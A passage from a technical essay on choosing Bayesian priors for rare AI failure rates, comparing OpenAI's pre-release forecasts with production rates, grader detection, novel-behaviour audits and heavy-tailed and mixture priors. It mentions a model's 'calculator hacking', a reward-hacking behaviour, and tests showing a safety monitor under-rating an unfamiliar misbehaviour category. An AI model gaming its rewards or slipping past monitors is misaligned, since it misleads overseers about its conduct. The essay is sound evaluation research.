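A developer who wants a prior based on this record needs to turn 20 errors into a distribution. Let x be the natural logarithm of the production rate divided by the forecast, so that x = 0 is a perfect forecast and errors of 2× in either direction are equally far from zero. The obvious choice is a lognormal error, which means that x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674σ of its mean, and half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.47 of the truth, so

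σ = ln(1.47) / 0.674 ≈ 0.57

For calculator hacking, x = ln(20.7) ≈ 3.03, which is 5.3 standard deviations from zero. A normal distribution produces a value that extreme (in either direction) about once in 8 million tries, but here it happened once in 20.

A normal distribution fits these errors poorly, even if we widen it to accommodate the outlier, because most of the forecasts were quite good and one was terrible. Setting σ to the root mean square of all 20 values of x gives 0.87, and the error for calculator hacking becomes a 1 in 2,000 event. But that σ implies a median error of 1.8×, clearly worse than the simulation achieved.

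Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. With 3 degrees of freedom, the median error implies a scale of ln(1.47)/0.765, or about 0.51. An error of 20.7× then has a probability of about 0.9%, or 1 in 110, and the chance of at least one such error in 20 independent categories is 17%. The choice of 3 degrees of freedom is a judgement, since 20 errors are too few to determine how heavy the tails are. With 10 degrees of freedom, the probability of a 20.7× error would be closer to 1 in 4,000.

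In the running example, where the estimate is 1 failure per million and the release limit is 3, these distributions assign very different probabilities to the rates that matter.

| Belief about the true rate | Above 3 per million | Above 8 per million |
|---|---|---|
| gamma(2, 2) | 1.7% | 0.0002% |
| Lognormal error, σ = 0.57 | 2.8% | 0.014% |
| Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.9% | 1.3% |
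| Share of OpenAI's 20 categories that missed by this factor | 15% | 5% |

The first two rows have nearly the same figure for the release limit, but their figures for a rate above 8 differ by a factor of about 70. The developer would probably not notice that difference before the release, but it strongly affects how 8 detections update the prior. Both fitted distributions also give overestimates and underestimates equal probability, which partly explains why the observed shares in the last row are higher.

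I wouldn't rely much on any of these numbers. They come from one model, and the 20 categories share the same graders, conversations and simulation software, so one flaw can distort several forecasts at once. If the flaw behind the calculator-hacking error is gone, the next set of errors may look much closer to lognormal. The failures were also far more common than those in the running example. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million, which is above the release limit of 3 per million.

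OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes forecasts made in the same way from GPT-5.4 traffic. The forecast for harassment, for example, is about 0.056% of replies. OpenAI warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. The card gives no production rates for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 still appears to be the only release with both blinded forecasts and production rates made public. Any later comparison for GPT-5.5 would have to allow for filters and other safeguards outside the model, which the forecasts do not account for and which OpenAI expects to lower the real rates.

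### Why the detection rate drops out of the comparison

OpenAI's graders surely miss some failures, so the absolute rates may all be too low, but the error factors above are still meaningful. Suppose a grader catches the same share g of real failures in simulation and production, where the true rates are λ_sim and λ_prod. The forecast is then gλ_sim and the measured production rate is gλ_prod. Dividing the measured rate by the forecast cancels g and leaves λ_prod/λ_sim, so the error factors can be calculated without knowing the detection rate.

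This works only if g is the same in both settings. Even then, false alarms push the ratio towards 1 because they add to both rates. If the true rates were 1 and 10 per 100,000 and the grader wrongly flagged another 5 in each setting, the measured rates would be 6 and 15, and a 10× error would look like 2.5×. In its GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly at different rates for the two models it was comparing.

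In the running example, the estimate of 1 per million covers all failures, but the count of 8 includes only those the monitoring caught. If the developer had made the estimate by running the deployment monitor on simulated conversations, 1 per million would be a rate of detected failures. The developer would then expect 10 detections in 10 million conversations, and 8 would be unremarkable. Anyone who publishes a pre-release estimate needs to say whether it covers all failures or only detected ones, because at a detection rate of 0.1 the two rates differ by a factor of ten.

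### Failures that nobody has thought to count

Graders can only count kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already described. Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their automated audit of the production sample found no new kinds.

The threshold comes from a Poisson calculation like those in the running example. The researchers assumed that the audit would always recognise a new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new behaviours to find. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing one or more behaviours above the threshold, which allows 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to appear 20 times has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%.

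Suppose the audit recognises each occurrence with a probability of only one half and still needs to recognise 10. Halving the recall has the same effect as halving the sample, so the threshold doubles to about 0.0057%. At the old threshold, the expected number of recognised occurrences is 10, and the chance of recognising fewer than 10 rises from 0.5% to 46%. If the audit instead cannot recognise half of all new behaviours, however often they occur, no threshold gives the 5% guarantee.

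There is little evidence for perfect recall. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this was a test in hindsight of one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI later tested a different monitor, which watches its internal coding agents and rates each transcript for severity from 0 to 4. To test how the monitor handled something unfamiliar, OpenAI deleted a known category from its instructions. Of the transcripts it had previously rated at severity 3, the monitor then rated 95% at severity 2 or above but fewer than half at severity 3, and human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4.

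Even if recall was perfect, the failure rate was 0.00286%, or about 29 per million. The developer in the running example would have wanted to reconsider the release at a tenth of that rate.

### When forecasts extrapolate beyond the test set

An estimate as low as 1 per million has to be extrapolated, for example by the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues, who tested it on at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had fitted it to. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically which way such forecasts err. Its analysis concerns the risk score of the most dangerous prompt in a deployment, which is related to the overall failure rate but distinct from it.

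The forecast's error has several sources. One is that the line is fitted to only a handful of points, which on average makes the forecast too high for deployments up to 10,000 times the size of the test set. Another is the assumption that dangerous prompts become rarer at a steady exponential rate as the risk score rises. If they thin out faster than that, the forecast is again too high, and if they thin out more slowly, it tends to be too low. The method therefore usually overestimates the risk when the tail is exponential or thins out faster.

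The remaining part matters when the test set happens to contain no prompts of some rare and dangerous kind. All the points on the line then come from ordinary prompts, while the worst prompt in deployment comes from the rare kind, so the forecast can be far too low. In the running example, suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is in a dialect the developer never considered, and that the model fails in 7% of those. The dialect alone adds 7 failures per million conversations, enough to raise the rate from 1 per million to 8. A test of 1,000 random conversations has a 90% chance of containing no conversation in that dialect.

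The reassuring half of the theory did not hold on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with a word from a list of obscenities. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. All the prompts came from a single dataset, so this doesn't establish a general rule, but a developer can't count on extrapolation to provide a safety margin.

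A pre-release forecast can also be wrong even when the test prompts resemble real traffic overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in the risk of their rarest prompts. The prompts responsible for the difference are so rare that they barely affect an overall comparison.

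The researchers' own remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the worst case on many practice sets of prompts. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and the test sets usually lacked the most effective attacks. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. It also made the worst leaks far less likely, but only because the researchers blocked changes that would have raised the risk on any prompt. In a trial without that restriction, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

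## Why a heavy-tailed prior gives way to contrary data and a gamma prior does not

The Gamma(2, 2) prior, like the lognormal and Student t distributions fitted to OpenAI's forecast errors, puts most of its probability within a factor of three of the developer's estimate. The three differ mainly in how fast their densities fall at much higher rates. A prior is heavy-tailed if its density falls slowly enough at extreme rates for strongly contrary data to override it. The gamma density falls exponentially, which is too fast.

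### The gamma compromise

The gamma posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the rate estimated from the data, with weight b/(b + dN) on the prior mean. That weight does not depend on K, so in the running example it stays at 2/3 however extreme the count. Eight detections give a posterior mean of 3.3 per million, 80 give 27 and 800 give 267. A developer who expected 1 detection and got 800 would still report only about a third of the rate that the count implies.

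The 95% interval after 8 detections runs from 1.6 to 5.7 per million, which excludes both the prior estimate of 1 and the observed rate of 8. The compromise of 3.3 also fits poorly with both the prior and the data. The prior assigned a probability of about 1% to rates above 3.3, and a true rate of 3.3 would produce 8 or more detections only about 2% of the time.

With a gamma prior, a given number of detections leaves the developer with the same relative uncertainty whether it confirms the estimate or contradicts it, so the conflict doesn't show in the width of the posterior. A gamma distribution's standard deviation divided by its mean is one over the square root of its shape parameter. Here the posterior's shape parameter is a + K = 10, so the ratio is 0.32. If the effective exposure had been 8 million conversations, 8 detections would have matched the estimate exactly, and the ratio would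 still have been 0.32.

A vaguer gamma prior has a smaller weight, but the weight is still fixed. In *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010) showed how much this can matter for a nuclear plant pump. They assumed an average probability of 0.001 that the pump fails to start, and chose a conjugate prior (one that keeps its form when updated, as the gamma does) designed to add as little information as possible beyond that average. If the pump then failed in 25 of 50 attempts, the posterior mean would be only about 0.05. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for letting the data dominate, would give about 0.5.

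For Poisson counts, the equivalent of their pump prior is a gamma with shape 0.5 and the same mean as the estimate, or gamma(0.5, 0.5) in the running example. Eight detections would raise its mean to 5.7 per million, and the prior would keep a weight of one third whatever the count. Cook (2008) warns in *robust priors* that it is easy to confuse a vague conjugate prior with a robust one. He writes that, in a certain sense, even an "informative" Cauchy prior (a Student t with 1 degree of freedom) is less informative than a "non-informative" conjugate one.

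### What a power tail does to the posterior

Now suppose the prior density falls as a power of the rate, so that for large λ it is proportional to λ^(−(c+1)) for some positive c. The likelihood of K detections is proportional to λ^K e^(−dNλ). If K is large, nearly all of the likelihood lies at rates where the power law holds, and multiplying the two gives

λ^(−(c+1)) × λ^K e^(−dNλ) = λ^(K−c−1) e^(−dNλ)

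This is a gamma(K − c, dN) density, with mean (K − c)/(dN). The prior's effect therefore stops growing with the count. It amounts to subtracting c detections from the count, whether the count is 20 or 2,000. With c = 1 and an effective exposure of 1 million, 80 detections give a posterior mean close to 79 per million, compared with 27 under gamma(2, 2).

The lognormal and Student t priors are not power laws in λ, so comparing them with the gamma takes a slightly different calculation. Let x = ln λ, with λ in failures per million, so that x = 0 at the estimate. The posterior mode of x is the value at which the log posterior density stops rising. The log-likelihood is Kx − dNe^x plus a constant, and its slope is K − dNλ. At the mode, this slope must equal the downward slope of the log prior density, which we can call the prior's pull:

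K − dNλ = pull(λ)

The pull is measured in detections, and it has a simple formula for each prior:

- For gamma(a, b), the pull is bλ − a.
- For a lognormal with standard deviation σ on the log scale, it is ln λ / σ².
- For a Student t on the log scale with ν degrees of freedom and scale s, it is (ν + 1) ln λ / (νs² + (ln λ)²).

A power tail has a constant pull of c. *Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation* (Meeden and Isaacson, 1977) showed that, under certain assumptions, the posterior for a quantity like the log rate is approximately normal around its mode when the observation is large. The mode of the log rate is therefore a reasonable basis for the comparison. For a gamma prior, this mode also gives the same rate as the posterior mean.

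With K = 8, dN = 1 and the widths fitted to OpenAI's errors (σ = 0.57, and s = 0.51 with ν = 3), the equations to solve are

gamma: 8 − λ = 2λ − 2, so λ = 3.3

lognormal: 8 − λ = ln λ / 0.57², so λ ≈ 3.9

Student t: 8 − λ = 4 ln λ / (3 × 0.51² + (ln λ)²), so λ ≈ 6.2

The same equations give the rate for other counts. All rates in this table are per million conversations.

| Detected count | Gamma(2, 2) | Lognormal | Student t | Data alone |
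|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 18.7 | 20 |
| 80 | 27.3 | 67.1 | 79.1 | 80 |

The choice between these priors hardly matters up to 4 detections. Beyond that, the gamma's pull grows in proportion to the rate, while the lognormal's grows only with the logarithm of the rate. The Student t's pull peaks at about 2.3 detections, when the rate is near 2.4 per million, then falls to 1.8 at 8 detections and 0.9 at 80.

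The intervals differ as much as the modes. After 8 detections, the 95% interval under the lognormal runs from about 1.7 to 7.5 per million, which narrowly excludes the observed rate of 8 per million. Under the Student t, it runs from about 2.2 to 12, which includes the observed rate but excludes the pre-release estimate. The Student t interval is much wider than the gamma's, as it should be, because a developer whose estimate has just failed has little evidence besides the 8 detections.

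Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern for their pump. They compared the conjugate prior with a logistic-normal prior, which is the lognormal's counterpart for probabilities, and with a Cauchy prior on the log-odds. In 50 attempts, the posterior mean followed the data from the second failure onwards under the Cauchy prior, and after more than three failures under the logistic-normal. The conjugate and logistic-normal priors had the same mean and 95th percentile, so an analyst who checked only those two figures could not have told them apart. But their 99.9th percentiles were about 0.01 and 0.03 respectively, and that difference was enough to produce very different answers as failures accumulated.

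### When the theory guarantees that the prior yields

In 1961 Bruno de Finetti suggested using heavy tails to handle outliers. In 1973 Philip Dawid gave conditions under which an outlying observation eventually has no effect on the posterior, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan proposed conditions that are easier to check. Both worked with location parameters, where an observation is the unknown quantity plus noise, as when an instrument's reading equals the true value plus an error. By the same argument, if the prior has the heavier tail, the prior eventually has no effect on the posterior.

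O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of this work. They object to compromises like the gamma's because the posterior can conflict with every source of information it combines. With heavy tails, the posterior typically favours one source and wholly or partly rejects the other as the conflict becomes extreme. They concede that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complicated as those in routine use. This is less of a worry for one failure rate and one count, but it would matter to a developer who models dozens of related failures together.

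A failure rate multiplies the exposure, so it behaves more like a scale parameter, which stretches the data, than like a location parameter. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, found that for scale parameters rejection is only partial. If the prior's tail falls as θ^(−(ρ+1)), where θ is the scale parameter, and the data's distribution has lighter tails, the limiting posterior is the likelihood multiplied by θ^(−(ρ+1)). This factor has the same form as the λ^(−(c+1)) in the derivation above, and it is why the prior always in effect subtracts c detections from the observed count.

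The leftover influence can be substantial when there are few data. Andrade and O'Hagan give an example of estimating an unknown spread from the measurements 1, 2, 2 and 4, plus a fifth that is an outlier and is the source to be rejected. As the outlier grows, the expected spread under a heavy-tailed data model levels off at 4.76, compared with 2.69 if the outlier is left out. Under a normal model, the expected spread grows without limit.

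Andrade and O'Hagan show that taking logarithms doesn't, in general, remove the leftover factor. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition and a scale parameter into a location parameter, but it also changes the tails. A density that falls as a power of λ falls exponentially in ln λ, which is too fast for the prior to be rejected completely. Complete rejection requires a prior whose tail is heavy on the log scale itself, like that of the Student t in the running example. In λ, that density falls as 1/λ divided by a power of ln λ, more slowly than any power law with positive c.

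In *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009) prove that as the centre of a Student t prior moves away from the data, the posterior approaches the one that a uniform prior would give. In a textbook example, earlier experience suggests that about 20% of patients will respond to a drug, but 16 of 20 respond. A conjugate prior worth 15 patients puts the posterior mean at 54%, roughly midway between the expected 20% and the observed 80%. With a Cauchy prior of matching location and scale on the log-odds, the posterior is much closer to the data.

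Their theorem requires the likelihood to fall off fast enough in both directions. On the log scale, a Poisson likelihood does so only if there is at least one detection. With no detections, the likelihood levels off as the rate approaches zero, because a rate of one per billion fits the data about as well as one per trillion. A heavy-tailed prior can therefore give way completely to a high count but not to a count of zero.

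### Tail-robust priors for counts

Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, worked out the theory directly for Poisson counts. They call a prior tail-robust if the gap between the posterior mean and the observed count shrinks to zero as the count grows (taking an effective exposure of 1). An ordinary gamma prior is not tail-robust. They replace it with gamma(α, β/u), where u is an unknown multiplier that stretches the prior towards higher rates, and give u its own prior, whose tail determines the gap.

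Their first choice for u is an inverse-gamma distribution, whose density falls as u^(−(1+γ)). When the count is very large, the posterior mean is then γ below it, which agrees with the power-tail derivation when c = γ. They call this prior approximately tail-robust because the gap is small when γ is small. To close the gap completely, the density has to fall roughly as 1/u, but a density proportional to 1/u has infinite total probability. Their second prior, which they call extremely heavy-tailed, divides 1/u by a power of the logarithm. This makes the total finite and still brings the gap to zero. The Student t prior on the log rate has the same kind of tail.

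With α = β = 2 and γ = 1, the inverse-gamma version turns the developer's gamma(2, 2) into a prior with density proportional to λ/(1 + 2λ)³ and a median of 1.2 per million. Eight detections give a posterior mean of about 7.2, so the gap is 0.8, already close to its limit of 1. But this prior assigns a 27% probability to rates above the release limit of 3 per million, compared with 1.7% under gamma(2, 2).

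Hamura and colleagues tested their priors on simulated sets of 200 counts. In one set-up they drew 95% of the true rates from gamma(2, 2), the same distribution as the developer's prior, and 5% from a distribution with a mean of 5. The gamma prior's error appears in the results for the outlying rates, which they averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

| Prior | Mean squared error, ordinary rates | Mean squared error, outlying rates | Outlying rates inside their 95% interval |
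|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.25 | 3.86 | 81% |
| Inverse-gamma multiplier | 0.24 | 3.30 | 88% |
| Extremely heavy-tailed multiplier | 0.28 | 2.86 | 92% |

When they made the ordinary rates more alike by setting half of them to exactly 1, the gamma's coverage of outlying rates fell to 70%, while the extremely heavy-tailed prior's stayed at 91%. The gamma did better when 10% of the rates were outliers, with 89% coverage in the first set-up, probably because the extra outliers widened the fitted gamma. Fitting a prior this way needs many counts. A developer with only one count has to choose how heavy the tail should be in advance, ideally from a record of past forecast errors.

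They also applied the priors to violent crime in 2,855 local areas of Tokyo. Compared with the two heavier-tailed priors, the gamma prior gave much lower estimates for the most extreme areas and nearly the same estimates for ordinary ones. Nobody knows the true risk in those areas, so the simulation is better evidence that the gamma prior's estimates are too low.

### The price of a heavy tail

A heavy-tailed prior loses some precision when the estimate was right, though the loss is small in the running example. If monitoring had caught 1 failure, as expected, the 95% interval would run from about 0.36 to 2.5 per million under the lognormal prior and from about 0.30 to 2.5 under the Student t. The more serious drawback is that, before release, the heavier tail implies a higher probability that the model is dangerous.

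A heavy-tailed prior also requires more computation. The gamma update takes two additions, whereas the posterior under a Student t prior requires numerical integration. For a single rate, this takes a few lines of code, and Kelly and colleagues no longer regard it as an obstacle. Many rates require more work. In one of Hamura and colleagues' simulations, the sampling algorithm for the extremely heavy-tailed prior needed about four times as many draws as the one for the gamma prior to reach the same accuracy.

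A heavy tail doesn't fully protect a developer who was far too confident. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, finds that Student t priors do not resolve the conflict when the prior is much too narrow as well as in the wrong place. If the developer had used a scale of 0.05 instead of 0.51, which amounts to claiming that half of all such forecasts are within 4% of the truth, the posterior after 8 detections would have two peaks, the higher one at 1.01 per million and a lower one near 5.7. The developer could report the higher peak and conclude that nothing had changed.

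The developer must also decide which source should give way before seeing the count, because choosing a model after seeing the 8 detections would let them pick the more convenient answer. Under Andrade and O'Hagan's rule, the source with the lighter tail prevails. A Poisson model has a light tail, so a heavy-tailed prior gives way to it. A developer who trusted the testing more than the monitoring could instead combine a light-tailed prior with a model for the counts that allows occasional large bursts. The 8 detections would then look like a burst, and the estimate would change little. If both tails are light, the result is a compromise, as with the gamma prior.

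Letting the data override the prior makes sense only if the failure count is trustworthy. Gagnon assumes that the data are reliable and the model for them is correct, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. In the running example, this means assuming that the detection rate of 0.1 is correct. A gamma prior keeps influencing the estimate even when the data contradict it, which happens to give some protection against an inflated count. A heavy-tailed prior removes that protection.

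A referee put a different objection to Fúquene and colleagues. Someone who has carefully built a prior from substantial evidence would want the posterior to reflect it, or would at least want to recognise and investigate the conflict. They reply that nobody knows their own beliefs well enough to distinguish a normal tail from a Student t tail with six degrees of freedom, so technical criteria such as robustness may as well settle the matter. They add that there is no harm in repeating the analysis with several priors. This is persuasive about the tail. (A mixture of the developer's prior with a broader one is another way to get a heavy tail.)

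The referee's point about investigating the conflict still applies, and the developer can run the predictive check with a heavy-tailed prior too. Under the Student t prior, the probability of 8 or more detections was about 1.7%, which is much higher than under gamma(2, 2) but still below the 5% threshold for a conflict.

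## Mixture priors that allow for the estimate being wrong

A heavy-tailed prior gives way to a high count, but it does not produce a probability that the estimate itself was at fault. A mixture prior does. Suppose the developer thinks the testing was probably sound, in which case gamma(2, 2) describes the failure rate well. The developer also admits a 10% chance that something went wrong, such as a simulation fault or a language missing from the tests, and then the rate could be much higher or lower. The prior is a weighted sum of these two beliefs:

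prior(λ) = w × dev(λ) + (1 − w) × rob(λ)

Here dev is the developer's original prior, w is the probability that it is the right one to use, and rob is the robust component, a broader distribution for the case where the estimate is wrong.

In the running example, let w = 0.9 and the robust component be gamma(0.5, 0.05). Its mean is 10 per million, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.01 to 50 per million. It carries as much information as 50,000 perfectly monitored conversations, compared with 2 million for gamma(2, 2). About a quarter of its probability lies below 1 per million, which allows for the possibility that a faulty test made the model look worse than it is.

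Allowing for the estimate being wrong makes the release harder to justify, because it raises the probability that the rate is above the release limit of 3 per million from 1.7% under gamma(2, 2) alone to 7.4% under the mixture.

### How the count changes the weight

To update the mixture, multiply both parts by the likelihood of the detected count K. For each component, prior times likelihood equals the component's own posterior multiplied by the probability it gave to K in advance. Call these predictive probabilities m_dev(K) and m_rob(K). Then

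posterior(λ) ∝ w × m_dev(K) × dev(λ | K) + (1 − w) × m_rob(K) × rob(λ | K)

The posterior is therefore also a mixture. Rescaling the two coefficients so that they add up to 1 gives the new weight on the developer's prior:

w′ = w × m_dev(K) / [w × m_dev(K) + (1 − w) × m_rob(K)]

The same rule is easier to use as odds:

w′/(1 − w′) = [w/(1 − w)] × [m_dev(K)/m_rob(K)]

The last factor, called a Bayes factor, compares how well the two components predicted the count. Both components are gamma distributions, so the negative binomial formula gives their predictive probabilities, and the usual additions update the components to gamma(2 + K, 3) and gamma(0.5 + K, 1.05).

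For 8 detections, m_dev is 0.00061 and m_rob is 0.029, so the count is about 48 times more probable under the robust component than under the developer's prior. The odds on the developer's prior therefore fall from 9 to 0.19, which gives a w′ of 0.16.

| Detected count | Predictive probability, developer's prior | Predictive probability, robust component | Developer's weight after the count | Posterior mean, per million |
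|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.0043 | 0.037 | 0.51 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 0.0016 | 0.032 | 0.31 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.0006 | 0.029 | 0.16 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 9.8 |

A single detection, the number the developer expected, slightly raises the probability that the estimate is sound. The estimate is still probably sound after 4 detections, about as likely to be sound as not after 6, and probably wrong after 8. After 8 detections, the 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 14 per million, close to the interval under the Student t prior.

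w′ compares two specific distributions, so reading 0.16 as the probability that the estimate was sound assumes that gamma(0.5, 0.05) fairly describes what happens when an estimate is wrong. w′ also isn't the probability that the model is safe enough. Even if gamma(2, 2) was the right prior, 8 detections leave a 59% probability that the rate is above 3 per million.

### Why a vaguer alternative can protect the estimate

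One could argue that gamma(0.5, 0.05) is too informative for the robust component, because nobody knows what the rate is if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the developer keeps w at 0.9 but replaces that component with the much vaguer gamma(0.5, 0.0005), which has a mean of 1,000 per million and carries as much information as 500 conversations.

With the vaguer component, the developer's weight after 8 detections is 0.56 instead of 0.16, and the posterior mean is 5.6 per million instead of 7.3. The vaguer component makes the developer's estimate harder to overturn, even though it allows for a wider range of failure rates. About three quarters of its probability lies above 100 failures per million, where a count as low as 8 would be extremely unlikely. Because it spreads its probability over so many possible counts, it gives 8 a probability of only 0.0044. Gamma(2, 2) gives 8 a probability about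 seven times lower still, but that isn't enough to overcome the prior odds of 9 to 1 in its favor.

This is a form of Lindley's paradox. With the shape fixed at 0.5 and a very small second parameter b, the predictive probability of any particular count is roughly proportional to √b, so the developer's weight approaches 1 for any fixed count, however high, as b approaches zero. For a given b, enough detections will still shift most of the weight away from the developer's estimate. Under gamma(0.5, 0.0005), the developer's weight falls to 0.16 at 10 detections instead of 8.

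Centring the vague component on the estimate makes things worse. A gamma(0.01, 0.01) component has the same mean as the developer's prior, 1 per million, and its standard deviation is 10. But nearly all its probability is close to zero, so after 8 detections the developer's prior still has a weight of 0.83.

A robust component has to describe the failure rates one would expect if the estimate were wrong. OpenAI's worst forecast was too low by a factor of about 20. A gamma(0.5, 0.05) component gives reasonable probability to errors of that size without putting most of its probability on thousandfold errors.

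### Robust mixtures in clinical trials

Most of the practical experience with these priors comes from medicine. A trial that compares a drug with a placebo can recruit fewer placebo patients if it also uses the placebo groups of earlier trials. But the new patients may differ from the earlier ones. In 2014 Heinz Schmidli and colleagues proposed the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior to deal with this. The statistician fits a model to the placebo results of the earlier trials, including how much they varied from trial to trial, and uses it to predict the placebo result in a new trial. The statistician then mixes that prediction, which is the informative part of the prior, with a weaker component in case the earlier trials prove irrelevant. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a case study by Holzhauer and Weber published by the drug company Novartis, describes this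 as the de facto standard.

The statistician still has to choose the robust component's weight, centre, spread and shape. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, tested these choices by simulation. In their simpler set-up, a trial of 20 patients borrows from an earlier study of 15, with a normally distributed outcome of known variance. They varied the gap between the old result and the true current mean from zero to extreme, and the robust component from nearly flat to as informative as data from two patients. They measured how often the analysis would declare an ineffective treatment effective, and how far the estimate was from the truth. They also studied trials with 20 treated patients and 20 controls.

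All four choices mattered, and they interacted. Putting less weight on the old data reduced both the gains when the sources agreed and the losses when they conflicted. When the robust component was very wide, the old data kept a high weight under moderate conflict, which is an instance of Lindley's paradox. The usual remedy is a robust component that carries only as much information as a single patient, and it reacted to conflict faster.

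The centre of the robust component mattered more than people had assumed. Statisticians often put it at the old study's mean. When the component was normal and carried one patient's worth of information, this choice made the false-positive rate rise towards 100% as the conflict grew, and the error of the estimate grew without limit. The error came from the robust component, which kept pulling the estimate towards the old mean even after the mixture had discarded the old data. Giving the component Student t tails with 3 degrees of freedom removed the problem under extreme conflict but produced slightly more false positives under moderate conflict. Centring it on the new data also capped the errors, but it made the prior depend on those data and more often left the posterior with two peaks.

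Spread and weight are the subject of Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*. They show that Lindley's paradox for normal outcomes arises because people widen the robust component and leave the weight alone. If the weight on the old data falls in step with the widening, the updated weights stay practically the same for every possible result. (Some of the paper's printed formulas have this relation the wrong way round, but its table of results has it right.)

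Their example is a trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls, earlier data equivalent to 100 controls and a target false-positive rate of 5%. When the prior gave equal weight to the earlier data and to a robust component equivalent to one patient, the false-positive rate reached 99% if the old and new controls differed by 50 standard deviations. Cutting the robust component to one sixty-fourth of a patient and the weight on the earlier data to 0.11 lowered that rate to 5.7%. For differences of up to 5 standard deviations, the worst rate was about 17% with either prior, so the change helps only with larger differences, which would rarely occur in a real trial.

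### Which findings carry over to rare failure counts

The growing error does carry over, because a gamma robust component has an exponential tail. Once that component has all the weight, the posterior mean is (K + 0.5)/1.05, which is 77 per million at 80 detections and 762 at 800. The shortfall grows with the count but is small next to that of gamma(2, 2) alone. A developer can cap it by using a robust component with a power tail. Ratta and colleagues note that for yes-or-no outcomes the false-positive rate cannot keep growing, since a probability cannot exceed 1. That limit helps little here, because an estimate of 1 per million could be too low by a factor of a million before the limit applied.

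The default of one patient's worth of information does not carry over because one conversation, unlike one patient's contribution to estimating an average response, provides almost no information about a failure that happens once in a million. A prior worth one conversation would be gamma(0.5, 0.000001), which has a mean of 500,000 failures per million and would leave the developer's weight at 0.97 after 8 detections.

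Weru and colleagues found that the centre of a normal component matters less as the component widens. That finding also doesn't apply to a gamma component, because widening a gamma shifts most of its probability to higher rates or towards zero.

Ratta and colleagues' joint adjustment works mathematically, and they extend it to binomial counts. In the Poisson example, lowering w from 0.9 to 0.58 while using the very vague gamma(0.5, 0.0005) gives a developer's weight of 0.16 at 8 detections, the same as the original result. But before release, the resulting mixture prior puts about 42% probability on a rate above the release limit, which is far too high to justify releasing the model.

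Two-peaked posteriors can occur with counts too, mainly when the developer's prior is narrow. There is little sign of them in the running example, where the density at 7 detections has a peak near 2.9 per million and is almost level between 5 and 6. But if the more confident gamma(20, 20) replaces gamma(2, 2), with the same robust component and w = 0.9, and monitoring catches 5 failures, the developer's weight is 0.46 and the posterior has peaks at about 1.15 and 4.3 per million. The lower peak is about 2.3 times as high as the trough between them, and Weru and colleagues suggest that a ratio above 2 can indicate strong separation. The posterior mean of 3.4 describes neither possibility well. A developer in that position should report both peaks and their weights, since the model is well within the release limit at one peak and over it at the other.

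Holzhauer and Weber make a related criticism, using data closer to failure counts. They model cardiovascular events in trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, where 64 earlier control groups had 116 patients with an event in about 13,300 patient-years, and the newer control groups had 52 in about 3,900. They point out that a mixture switches abruptly from using the old data to discarding them, and may behave badly when it is unclear whether a conflict exists. The same abrupt shift appears in the running example between 5 and 8 detections. The rate estimated from the data alone rises by 3 per million, while the posterior mean rises by 4.1, because each extra detection both raises the estimate and shifts weight to the robust component.

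Their alternative lets the old and new log rates differ by an unknown amount and gives that difference a double-exponential prior with a scale of 0.5. The prior peaks sharply at zero, so small differences have little effect, and the influence of the old data fades gradually as the difference grows. In terms of the failure rate, it has a power tail with c = 2, so at very high counts its effect is to subtract 2 detections. Holzhauer and Weber cite simulations in which this approach outperformed the mixture for event rates. The choice made little difference in the rosiglitazone data because there were plenty of new data. It could matter more for a developer with a handful of detections, but the double exponential has no weight that can be read as the probability that the estimate was sound.

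### Fixing the weight before release

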